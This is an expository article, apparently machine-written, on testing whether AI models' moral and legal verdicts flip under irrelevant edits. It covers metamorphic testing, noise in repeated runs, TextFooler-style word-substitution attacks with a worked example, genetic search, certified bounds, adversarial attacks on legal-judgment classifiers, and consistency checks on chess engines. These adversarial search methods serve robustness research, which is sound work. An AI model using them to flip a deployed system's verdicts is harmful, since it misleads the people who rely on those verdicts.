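# Generating and searching for irrelevant edits that flip AI verdicts in moral and legal cases

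## What an irrelevant edit is and what a changed verdict shows

Researchers use irrelevant edits to test whether an AI system judges moral and legal cases on the facts that matter. They change a detail that should not affect the verdict, then compare the system's answers to the original and edited cases. The systems are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in writing. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* that such models already give moral advice to millions of people, help moderate online speech and assist lawyers with research and litigation.

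Here is a short case in three versions, each followed by the question whether Nadia is at fault.

- **Original:** On a rainy evening Nadia told her flatmate that the landlord had called off the next morning's inspection. She knew this was false. She wanted him to sleep well before an exam.
- **Weather changed:** The same text, but the evening is clear.
- **Intention changed:** The same text, but Nadia wanted the landlord to find her flatmate's room in a mess.

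Each version is a normative case, a described situation that calls for a moral or legal verdict. The verdict is the tested model's categorical answer ("at fault", "not at fault"). An edit, or perturbation, is a controlled change to the text. Replacing the rain with a clear sky is an irrelevant edit because it gives no reason under the applicable moral standard to judge Nadia differently. Replacing her purpose is a material edit because it gives such a reason, so the verdict may or should change. The original and each edited version form a minimal pair, two texts that differ in one controlled feature. A flip is a change of verdict between the original and an edited version, and the flip rate is the share of edited versions that produce a flip.

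Published tests include edits similar to both of these. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses 73 moral minimal pairs, one of which contrasts lying to save innocent lives with lying to save one's public face, a material edit of purpose like Nadia's. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) treat details such as weather as morally irrelevant. In one of their examples, adding the sentence "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season" to a story about a relationship conflict changed the verdicts of at least three of four models.

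Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the case. Rain has no bearing on Nadia's lie but could decide a case about a driver who failed to brake in time. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) inserted short emotional stories before moral questions. They first removed the extreme stories, such as those about a death in the family, because such an event might excuse someone from their usual duties. People can disagree about which details are irrelevant, and investigators have several ways to check.

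### Testing without an answer key

Write *x* for the original case, *t* for an irrelevant edit, *t(x)* for the edited text and *f* for the model. The invariance requirement is then

f(x) = f(t(x)).

Neither side of the equation contains the correct verdict, so a tester can check it without knowing whether Nadia is at fault. Software engineers have used this idea for decades. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains it through the "oracle", which is whatever determines if a program has passed a test. The obvious oracle is a list of right answers. Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, instead uses a relation between two outputs. A tester who doesn't know what 3,187² is still knows that (−3,187)² must be the same number, so a program that returns two different results has a fault. The tester can check the same relation on as many inputs as they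 can generate.

Moral and legal questions need this more than arithmetic does. Human ratings are expensive, and Kilov and colleagues note that AI-generated responses now contaminate the online surveys that used to supply them. A second language model could grade the answers, but only if the tester assumes that it already has the ability being tested. In law, if a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody can check a prediction that the suspect would reoffend. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give this example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* and treat invariance as a simple member of a larger family of consistency rules.

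Without an answer key, a pass shows little. A model that answers "at fault" to every case passes perfectly. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own test, which compares the lists of morally relevant features that models produce, not their verdicts. A generic, template-like list would score as fully invariant but show no moral sensitivity. Material edits supply part of the missing evidence. If a model gives the same verdict on all three versions of Nadia's story, the weather didn't affect its verdict, which is correct, but her purpose may not have affected it either.

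### What a flip proves

Suppose the change of weather is irrelevant and Nadia's case has one right answer. The edited case then has the same right answer. If the model returns "at fault" for one version and "not at fault" for the other, at least one verdict is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Exactly one is wrong if those are the only two possible verdicts, but both can be wrong if there are more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva allow five, including "all at fault" and "no one at fault", so a model could move from one wrong answer to another.

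The argument depends on both of its assumptions. Edits that seem harmless often are not. Terragni describes a hand check of 937 apparent violations from tests of three models on general language tasks. About 62% were genuine. The rest were false alarms for reasons such as an edit that had shifted the meaning, or two different outputs that were both acceptable.

The assumption that a case has a single right answer can also fail. Fluri and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, taking the truth to exist but to be unknown. If the reasons for blaming Nadia and for excusing her are equally strong, however, either verdict is defensible, and a flip may show indifference rather than error. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a work on language models in legal practice, similarly suggests that when a question admits several legal approaches, some or all of a model's conflicting answers may be viable.

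Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, offer the best evidence on this. They wrote 500 questions from United States federal appeals decisions in which a judge dissented, and asked each model every question 20 times in identical words. A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which a model had found for opposite parties. The expert found that the model had weighed the arguments or interests differently from one run to the next, and that none of the legal analysis was unsound.

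That finding doesn't show that the cases were evenly balanced, because judges can also disagree when one of them is mistaken. If balance were the main cause of the instability, different models should be unstable on the same questions, but they mostly weren't. All three main models were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated, and the correlations between models were only 0.12 to 0.18. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had picked only hard cases, so there was less variation in difficulty to make the models' instability correlate. Even so, much of the instability seems to come from the particular model rather than the law.

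A flip on a balanced case can still be a defect. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme describe a Virginia judge who tossed a coin to settle a hard custody dispute. The state's Supreme Court removed the judge from the bench. The objection to the coin toss holds even if either parent would have been an acceptable choice. A model is arbitrary if irrelevant edits push balanced cases both ways about equally often, and biased if one detail always pushes them against the same kind of person. This bias can be detected without knowing the correct verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found the arbitrary pattern for small surface edits, which did not systematically shift blame.

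### Separating flips from noise

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same text can yield different verdicts on different occasions. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero the output should be nearly fixed, but often it isn't. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that at temperature zero, Claude 3.5 gave mixed verdicts on 10.6% of their questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These were 2024 models tested on deliberately hard cases, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but inconsistency of this kind affects any comparison of two verdicts.

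If a model returns verdict A with probability 0.9 and verdict B with probability 0.1 on a certain case, two runs on the identical text will sometimes give different verdicts. The chance of A then B is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of B then A is the same, so the verdicts will differ in 18% of pairs. An investigator who ran 1,000 such cases, once in the original and once with the weather changed, would expect 180 flips even if the weather had no effect.

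In practice the probability is unknown and has to be estimated from repeated runs. If B runs yield B₀ verdicts of one kind and B₁ of the other, the estimated chance that two runs agree is 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)). *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives this formula for classifiers retrained on different samples of data, but the counting is the same for repeated answers from one model. If twenty runs split 18 to 2, the estimated chance that two runs disagree is 72/380, or about 19%.

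The usual remedy is to run each version several times and compare the majority verdicts. The table shows how often two majority verdicts on the same unedited text would differ.

| Probability of verdict A | One run each | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 34% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting over a model's repeated answers quickly removes occasional slips. It helps little when the model is close to undecided, and not at all when each verdict has probability 0.5, so noise and balanced cases tend to occur together. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimated that an edit flips a verdict with probability 0.15 to 0.25 when a model's repeated answers to the original were nearly all the same, and 0.35 to 0.55 when they varied widely.

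The measure of noise also has to match the measure of flips. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared the majority verdict from three runs on the original case with a single verdict on each edited version. Surface edits (removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one) flipped 7.5% of verdicts. They judged this to be largely within the noise, because three runs on the original case were not unanimous in 8.3% of cases on average. But three runs fail to agree more often than a fourth run departs from their majority. For a model that gives one of two verdicts with probability 0.9, the first happens 27% of the time and the second 12%. With two possible verdicts, the second rate is always between one third and two thirds of the first, so 8.3% would correspond to between 2.8% and 5.5% of verdicts flipping from noise alone. The conversion is only approximate with five verdicts,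 but it leaves room for a small real effect of surface edits.

Majority verdicts hide changes in probability that are too small to flip them. An edit that lowers the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves A as the majority verdict, yet the model now returns B four times as often. Shaw and colleagues avoid this by reading the probabilities directly. For a choice between an action that follows a moral rule and one that violates it, they divide the probability of the first by the sum of the two probabilities and measure how much an inserted story changes the result. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares the whole distribution of a model's responses before and after an edit. It reports how far the distribution moved and a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the edit had no effect.

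Noise does not explain all the changes in a model's answers. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast future events, they asked the identical question four times as a control, and randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large discrepancies they had found between paraphrases. Flips caused by noise still matter, because a person who asks a deployed model for a verdict typically gets one answer and never sees which verdict the model would give most often.

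### Typical edits and the worst permitted edit

An investigator can ask how often a typical irrelevant edit flips a verdict, or whether any permitted edit flips it. To estimate how often, the investigator samples edits from a collection, applies them and reports the flip rate. To find out whether any edit works, the investigator searches by trying many edits on the same case and keeping those that move the model towards a different verdict. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If each of 100 edits had an independent 1% chance of flipping a case's verdict, the average flip rate would be 1%, but the chance that at least one edit flips it would be 63%.

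In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, each story received three surface edits and went to four models, which makes twelve verdicts per story. The flip rate was 7.5%, yet 41% of the stories had at least one flip. If flips were independent, about 61% of the stories would have had one, so the flips were concentrated in the more fragile stories.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) sampled paraphrases rather than searching for ones that change a model's answer. Its test questions ask a model whether to attend first to a living subject or to an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote one paraphrase of each of 285 questions, and two other models rejected any that changed the content, leaving 262. Across the four models tested, the paraphrases produced no statistically reliable shift in how often the living subject came first. The paper rightly adds that this does not establish that arbitrary rewording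 has no effect. One paraphrase per question, written without regard to its effect on the models, gives almost no information about how much the most disruptive paraphrase would change their answers.

Search is more exposed to noise than sampling is. If a search tries 20 edits that have no effect, with a single run each, on the model that returns B one time in ten, the chance of seeing B at least once and wrongly reporting a successful edit is 88%. Anyone who finds a flip this way has to run both versions again and judge the edit by the new runs alone. One confirmed flip refutes the claim that the model is invariant on that case. A failed search proves much less, because it may have missed a flip, a limitation that Fluri and colleagues note for all incomplete methods of looking for bugs.

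## Hand-written variants and word-substitution search, up to 2023

Long before anyone gave a moral case to a language model, psychologists were editing short written cases, called vignettes, by hand to see whether changes that shouldn't matter affected people's judgments. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. Most preferred the certain outcome when the text counted the lives saved and the gamble when it counted the deaths, although the numbers were equivalent. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected their judgments, including those of professional philosophers.

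HYPO, by contrast, made only edits that were meant to matter. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built this program in the 1980s to argue cases in American trade-secret law. It placed each case on a set of dimensions, which are legally relevant scales on which a case can be stronger or weaker for one side. One dimension was the number of outsiders to whom a company had disclosed its secret. HYPO could raise that number from two to hundreds to produce a hypothetical in which the company's claim was weaker. Because the program worked on structured facts instead of prose, a change of wording could not affect it, but experts had to write every dimension in advance.

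### Contrast sets and CheckList

Neural networks that read prose can pick up patterns in the wording that have nothing to do with the task. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a test for this in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. The people who built a dataset make small changes by hand to some of its test items, typically changing the right answer. In one example, a model must decide whether an argument against school uniforms supports or opposes a claim. Changing "worn" to "banned" in the claim reverses the answer and leaves almost every other word in place. These are material edits, and each needs a new correct label. A model passes a contrast set only if it answers every item correctly.

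Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them about moral or legal verdicts. Models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. One person could write roughly 1,000 edited items in about a week. The team kept models out of the writing so that the edits would not be biased towards one model's quirks. They described adversarial examples, which change a model's answer while the right answer stays the same, as almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets.

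They also explained why material edits are hard to automate. A program can paraphrase a sentence by rule, but to change a case's correct answer it usually has to locate the boundary between the two answers, and a program that can do that can already do the task. Irrelevant edits avoid this difficulty because they leave the label unchanged, which helps explain why researchers developed automatic methods for them first.

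*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combines both kinds of edit in one testing method, CheckList. As *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes it, an invariance test applies edits that should leave the prediction unchanged, and a directional expectation test applies edits that should change it in a stated way. For Nadia's lie about the inspection, an invariance test could replace the rain with a clear sky, and a directional test could change her purpose. CheckList also uses simple cases with known answers, which would expose a model that outputs "at fault" for every case, and includes software for generating many test cases. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

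### Word-substitution search step by step

Word-substitution search uses the model's outputs to choose an edit, whereas a CheckList user chooses an edit for its meaning before running the model. The models in this work were classifiers, small neural networks trained on labelled examples to sort texts into a fixed set of categories. A classifier returns a score for each category and normally returns the same scores each time it is run on the same text, so these tests mostly avoid the random variation between runs that complicates tests of language models.

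The best-known method is TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It looks for an edited text *X′* such that

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

where *F* is the classifier's label, *Sim* is a computed score for similarity of meaning and *ε* is the lowest similarity allowed. The search is black-box, but it needs the classifier's scores as well as its labels. It runs as follows.

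1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score for the original label falls. If the deletion flips the label, add the rise in the new label's score. Rank the words by the result and drop function words such as "the".
2. For the highest-ranked word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms. These are words whose vectors, the lists of numbers that represent them, lie close to the original's. Keep only those with the same part of speech.
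3. Put each candidate into the text and discard it if the similarity score falls below the limit.
4. If any remaining candidate flips the label, choose the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stop.
5. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the original label's score most and go to the next word.

Suppose a classifier scores the sentence "The guard shoved the prisoner and refused him water" at 0.70 for "violation" and 0.30 for "no violation". These scores are invented for illustration.

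| Word deleted | Score for "violation" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| refused | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| shoved | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| water | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| prisoner | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| guard | 0.68 | 0.02 |

Deleting "refused" flips the label, so its importance is the fall of 0.22 in one score plus the rise of 0.22 in the other. The search starts with this word. It rejects "refusal" because it is a noun. "Denied" gives a score of 0.66 and "declined" gives 0.57. Neither flips the label, so the search keeps the lower-scoring "declined" and moves on to "shoved". Replacing that with "pushed" gives 0.53, "jostled" 0.47 and "nudged" 0.41. The last two flip the label, and the search chooses "jostled" because it leaves the sentence closer to the original. The output is "The guard jostled the prisoner and declined him water", with the verdict "no violation".

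The method's main weakness is that its similarity limit measures general meaning and doesn't account for which differences are legally material. In this example, jostling is milder than shoving, and a court deciding whether the treatment was severe enough to break the law might care about the difference. Later studies found that many word-substitution examples had changed the meaning.

Jin and colleagues ran the search on seven datasets of news, reviews and sentence pairs. One of their targets was BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapted to many classification tasks. On film reviews averaging 215 words, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% after the search changed 6.1% of the words. The search queried the model an average of 1,134 times per review.

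### Greedy search, genetic search and certified bounds

TextFooler is a greedy search that settles one word at a time and never goes back, so it can miss a flip that needs two changes which look unpromising separately. A genetic search keeps a population of edited texts, repeatedly altering them at random and combining the more successful ones. This explores more combinations but takes longer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used a genetic search with 60 texts and 40 rounds, which took more than three hours on 1,000 film reviews for one of the paper's models.

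A weak search makes a model look more stable than it is, because it misses edits that would flip the verdict. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared three search methods, giving each the same candidate words and the same limits. On film reviews that BERT had classified correctly, TextFooler, a greedy search, flipped 71.4%. A particle-swarm search, which like a genetic search works on a population of texts, flipped 87.1%. The paper's own method, which carries several of the best partial edits forward at each step, flipped 89.9% and changed the fewest words. On short sentence pairs, however, greedy search beat the particle swarm.

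Even the strongest of these searches tries only a fraction of the permitted edits. Jia and colleagues calculated that the median film review in their data had 10³¹ permitted combinations of substitutions, so they computed a certified bound that covers every combination without listing them all. For each word, the method finds the lowest and highest value of each number in the vectors of its permitted substitutes. It then calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could reach, layer by layer, up to the final scores. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, no permitted combination can change the answer. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the ranges also include values that no real word would produce.

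A model's robust accuracy is the share of cases it gets right under every permitted edit. Search gives an upper bound on this share, and the certificate gives a lower bound. The table shows Jia and colleagues' results for one type of network on film reviews.

| Training | Certified (lower bound) | After genetic search (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly substituted copies added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
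| To tighten the certified bound | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The true figure could lie anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2% for the network trained on randomly substituted copies. The two bounds are nearly equal for the network trained with the certificate in mind, but that training also lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%.

A certificate's value depends on its list of permitted words. Jia and colleagues considered a shortcut that would make the model treat all neighbouring words as identical. They found that chains of near-synonyms joined 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into one group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They rejected the shortcut and compared every substitute with the original word, so that a series of small changes could not take a text far from its original meaning. For legal cases, someone would have to make a list of words that are interchangeable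 in law, and "shoved" and "jostled" might not qualify as a pair.

Yang and colleagues also measured how common the harmful edits were. For each text, they drew 5,000 random combinations of substitutions, changing up to a quarter of the words, and counted how often the model still answered correctly. BERT stayed correct in more than nine out of ten draws for 90.66% of film reviews. Yet their search could flip its answer on 89.9% of the reviews it had originally classified correctly. Edits that fool the model therefore exist for most reviews, but they are a small share of the possible edits.

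### Attacks on legal judgment prediction

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's decision from a written account of the facts. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, Raj and Devi (2023) attacked classifiers built for this task with a search much like TextFooler's. They ranked words by the effect of deleting them, substituted near-synonyms, and required a similarity score of at least 0.5 between the original and edited texts.

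The results cover three datasets. In ECHR, from the European Court of Human Rights, the classifier predicts whether the court found any violation. In ILDC, from the Supreme Court of India, it predicts whether the court accepted a petition. In SCOTUS, from the United States Supreme Court, it predicts which of 14 subject areas a case belongs to, such as civil rights or criminal procedure. Only the European and Indian results concern verdicts, because a changed label in SCOTUS is an error about the topic.

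The table shows the accuracy of H-BERT, a network that reads a long document in overlapping chunks. Raj and Devi's other classifiers read only the last 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of documents that average between 1,619 and 5,853 words.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Back-translation, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
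| ECHR | 81.03% | 39.18% | 46.10% | 69.32% |
| SCOTUS | 78.02% | 43.19% | 45.02% | 61.53% |
| ILDC | 74.89% | 37.21% | 42.03% | 58.29% |

H-BERT was among the more robust models. BERT's accuracy on the Indian cases fell from 67.24% to 22.59%. Guessing at random between the two possible outcomes would be right about half the time, so the 22.59% reflects a deliberate search for errors and does not estimate how often the system would fail in ordinary use.

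Raj and Devi tried two defences. Back-translation, which adds copies of the training texts that a program has translated into French and back, helped only a little. Adversarial training worked much better. They trained each model for three passes on the original cases, then for seven more on a mixture of original and attacked cases with the original labels. H-BERT's accuracy on unattacked cases rose slightly on ECHR, to 83.67%, but fell on ILDC, to 71.53%. It is unclear from their description whether they ran a new search against the retrained models. If they reused examples that had fooled the old models, the last column of the table overstates the gain, because a new search would target the retrained models' own weaknesses.

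The quality of the edits is also somewhat doubtful. In one published example from an Indian judgment, "failed to tell" became "faulted to tell". The change gives no legal reason for a different outcome, but the new phrase is ungrammatical. The surrounding text was already corrupt, with "companyld number" where the court presumably wrote "could not". A similarity limit of 0.5 is also likely to be weak protection in a document of several thousand words, because replacing one decisive word may barely change the score.

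In *Knowledge is Power*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used the law's distinction between the facts that decide a case and everything else in its description. If Bob robbed Alice of her car, the robbery is causal, while Bob's age and race and the writer's punctuation and function words are non-causal. A model should respond only to the causal part. They found that the words that most influenced Legal-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal texts, were mostly punctuation marks and function words. In one European case, removing the word "the" changed the model's prediction from a violation of article 3 to violations of articles 3 and 5.

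Chen and colleagues consulted legal experts and then tested edits to punctuation, articles, prepositions, auxiliary verbs and paragraph numbers, together with a broader word-level attack. They state that such edits changed at least 14.40% of Legal-BERT's judgments, but their own table of results does not support that figure. On the main European task, Legal-BERT's flip rate was between 0.17% and 0.34%, depending on the type of edit. Its highest rate in the table is 11.27%, for word-level edits on a dataset of contract clauses sorted by topic. Chen and colleagues concede that those edits can remove words such as "vegetables" that even a person would need to identify the topic, so some of them are material.

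Their two remedies were CIESAM, which filters non-causal text out of the training data, and CASAM, which limits how much causal and non-causal words influence each other inside the network.

| Flip rate on the main European task | Function words edited | Word-level edits |
|---|---|---|
| Legal-BERT | 0.22% | 0.34% |
| CIESAM | 0.31% | 0.46% |
| CASAM | 0.11% | 0.25% |

CASAM did slightly better than Legal-BERT, and CIESAM did slightly worse. The paper claims that both beat Legal-BERT by at least 14% on this task, which cannot be right because Legal-BERT already kept more than 99.6% of its predictions. The paper calls the share of unchanged predictions a "certified ratio", but this share covers only the edits tried and, unlike Jia and colleagues' bound, proves nothing about other edits.

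Chen and colleagues also tested cases selected because changing a single function word could alter a model's prediction. On these, Legal-BERT's flip rate was 11.12% for European cases and 58.10% for contract clauses, compared with 7.83% and 17.44% for their own method. The selection probably explains most of the gap between 0.22% and 11.12%, and a reader who saw only the 11.12% would greatly overestimate how often punctuation and function words changed a predicted judgment.

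All of these figures come from systems that large language models have since superseded. Standard BERT has 110 million parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and each classifier learned one task from labelled examples. Large language models answer questions about cases they were never specifically trained to judge. The search procedure remained in use after the older models were replaced, and in later versions a language model writes the edits.

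### Searching for disagreement between models

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, searched for disagreement between two models instead of a flip in one model's judgment. They tested how well nine language models, from simple tables of word frequencies to GPT-2, predicted which of two eight-word sentences a person would be more likely to encounter. On randomly paired sentences, the models mostly agreed and predicted human choices about equally well. The researchers then looked for controversial pairs, in which one model rated the first sentence more probable and another rated the second more probable.

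Golan and colleagues selected some of their sentence pairs from existing text and built others by search. The search started with a natural sentence and replaced words to make it less probable under one model while keeping it at least as probable under the other. Swapping the two models' roles produced the second sentence of the pair. They asked 100 people for their judgments only after the search had finished, and they call the search objective "independent of correctness". If the question has one right answer and the models disagree, at least one model must be wrong, just as at least one verdict must be wrong in a flip. On the pairs built by search, every model except GPT-2 matched people's judgments significantly less well than other people's answers did.

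The same objective could guide a search over moral and legal cases, although Golan and colleagues did not try it on verdicts. If two models both find Nadia at fault but disagree after an irrelevant edit, at least one has changed its verdict. A search for irrelevant edits that make models disagree would therefore also find violations of invariance. The method could also compare models on a single unedited case, which avoids having to decide whether an edit is irrelevant.

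Disagreement is harder to interpret for verdicts than for sentence probabilities. Golan and colleagues could settle each dispute by asking people which sentence they were more likely to encounter, but if two models disagree about a closely balanced moral case, people may be divided too. The search can also produce nonsense when only the models' scores constrain it, such as "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". A case description that garbled would have no clear verdict. The search also misses errors that two models share, because the models then agree, and Golan and colleagues suggest adding other procedures to find failures common to all models.

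## The 2023 consistency tests: chess, human-rights cases and bail

Disagreement between two models can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues built a general method for finding errors in a single model by comparing its answers to related questions. They wanted to test systems whose answers people cannot check, either because the system outperforms every human or because people dispute the right answer. They tried the method on chess engines, forecasts of future events and two kinds of legal decision.

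### The rule and its guarantee

Each test uses a rule with two parts. *P* is a relation between inputs that a person can check, and *Q* is a relation that must then hold between the correct answers, even if nobody knows them. A model *f* is consistent with the rule if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

In the invariance requirement, *P* is the condition that the second text differs from the first only by an irrelevant edit, and *Q* is the condition that the two answers are the same. Other rules allow the answers to differ. In one example from Fluri and colleagues, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. A team cannot win without surviving the group stage, so the model must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If the model answers 40%, at least one of its two forecasts is wrong.

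A testing method is sound if every violation it reports is a real error, and complete if it finds every error. Fluri and colleagues preferred soundness, so they mostly chose rules that hold without exception and accepted missing errors that break no such rule. Software testers sometimes use looser rules instead and have a person sort the real errors from the false alarms.

For irrelevant edits, soundness depends on whether *P* holds, and one of the paper's own examples shows that it can easily fail. The original question asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050. One paraphrase asks about 100 "casualties", a word that often includes the wounded. A good forecaster could reasonably give the paraphrase a higher probability, but the paper requires equal answers to both questions.

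### Searching for inconsistent chess positions

Chess supplies rules that leave less room for dispute. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays better than any human. Leela evaluates a position on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The number of search steps, or nodes, controls how long it thinks. The main tests used 400 nodes and these four rules:

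- **Board transformation:** If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board should not change its evaluation.
- **Position mirroring:** Exchanging White's and Black's situations should leave the evaluation the same for the player to move.
- **Forced move:** If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation.
- **Recommended move:** Making the move that Leela considers best should not change the evaluation.

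The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

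Large inconsistencies were rare but sometimes severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate.

The tests compare evaluations rather than chosen moves because a tiny change in evaluation can switch an engine between two equally good moves, while two very different evaluations can lead to the same move. Fluri and colleagues make this point in their online summary of the work, and it also applies to verdicts.

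A reader of that summary doubted that Leela was superhuman with so few nodes. Fluri and colleagues replied with an outside estimate that a 2021 version had a rating of about 3,000 with 100 nodes, higher than any human has achieved, and the reader largely withdrew the objection. Leela became more consistent as it searched more nodes, but only gradually. Increasing the nodes from 400 to 3,200 cut violations of the recommended-move rule by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference.

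Random sampling finds rare failures inefficiently, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic search. It starts with 1,000 random boards without pawns and scores each one by the difference between Leela's evaluation of that board and of the same board rotated by 180 degrees. The search selects high-scoring boards, pairs them at random and exchanges pieces between them. For example, if both players have a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, the search can swap the two knights for the two bishops.

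It then makes a small random change to every board. It may move a piece to an empty square, play a legal move that captures nothing, change whose turn it is, rotate or reflect the board, or replace a piece with another type for both players. After at most 20 rounds, the search starts again with new random ones, until it has examined 50,000 boards.

The chess search always applies the same rotation and varies the position, whereas word-substitution search keeps the case fixed and varies the edit. A moral equivalent of the chess search would rewrite Nadia's story repeatedly until replacing the rain with a clear sky flipped the verdict. Finding such a version would prove that the model has failures of this kind, but not whether it is stable on the original story.

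Fluri and colleagues ran the genetic search three times against Leela with 1,600 nodes and compared it with random sampling of the same number of boards.

| Difference in evaluation | Random sampling | Genetic search, range of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% to 3.8% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
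| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08% to 0.2% |

The paper reports that the genetic search found up to nine times more failures, based on a first run in which 0.09% of boards exceeded 0.75, against a baseline of 0.01%. This multiple is imprecise because 0.01% of 50,000 boards is only about five boards. Using the second run's 0.2% would raise the multiple to twenty.

The genetic search found more large differences because its score directs it towards boards on which rotation matters most. Fluri and colleagues do not explain why it found fewer small ones. The most likely reason is that the genetic search compared each board with one rotated copy, while random sampling, as the paper describes it, compared each board with seven rotated or reflected copies and recorded the largest difference. Each randomly sampled board therefore had seven chances to exceed 0.05.

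The June 2023 version of the paper offers some support for this explanation. At the 0.05 threshold, it gave 3.7% for random sampling and 9.3% for the genetic search, and it claimed up to 40 times more failures. Those numbers would make sense if both methods had used a single rotation, although the paper does not say that they did. If the explanation is right, the nine-fold figure understates the benefit of search.

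Stockfish, another leading engine, also broke all four rules. Fluri and colleagues tested a version that evaluates positions with a neural network and an older one that uses formulas written by experts. To match Leela's playing strength, the older version had to search 4.1 million nodes and the neural one 81,000. The older version was generally more consistent, but it lost this advantage when it was also limited to 81,000 nodes. This suggests that its consistency came from longer search rather than from better evaluation of individual positions.

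### Paraphrasing the facts of human-rights cases

For their first legal test, Fluri and colleagues drew 500 cases from a European Court of Human Rights dataset. Each case is a numbered list of facts, from which the model predicts whether the Court found a violation. Legal-BERT turns each fact into numbers. A small additional network, which the researchers trained for this task, gives each fact an attention weight, combines the facts using these weights and produces the verdict.

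GPT-3.5-turbo was the proposer, the model that writes the candidate edits. The researchers asked it to paraphrase one fact with exactly the same information and in the same formal style, and left all the other facts unchanged. They tried two ways of choosing the fact:

- **At random:** They picked ten facts from each case and obtained three paraphrases of each, which made 30 edited versions. They left out very short facts, which are hard to paraphrase, and the opening fact, which is nearly the same in every case. This is a black-box test because it uses only the classifier's outputs.
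- **By weight:** They picked the fact with the highest attention weight and obtained three paraphrases of it. This is a white-box test because it reads the classifier's internals.

Paraphrasing a random fact rarely flipped the verdict, and did so only when the classifier's original probability of a violation was close to 50%. Paraphrasing the most heavily weighted fact flipped 50% of the "no violation" verdicts and 7% of the "violation" verdicts. Fluri and colleagues interpret this imbalance as a strong bias towards finding a violation.

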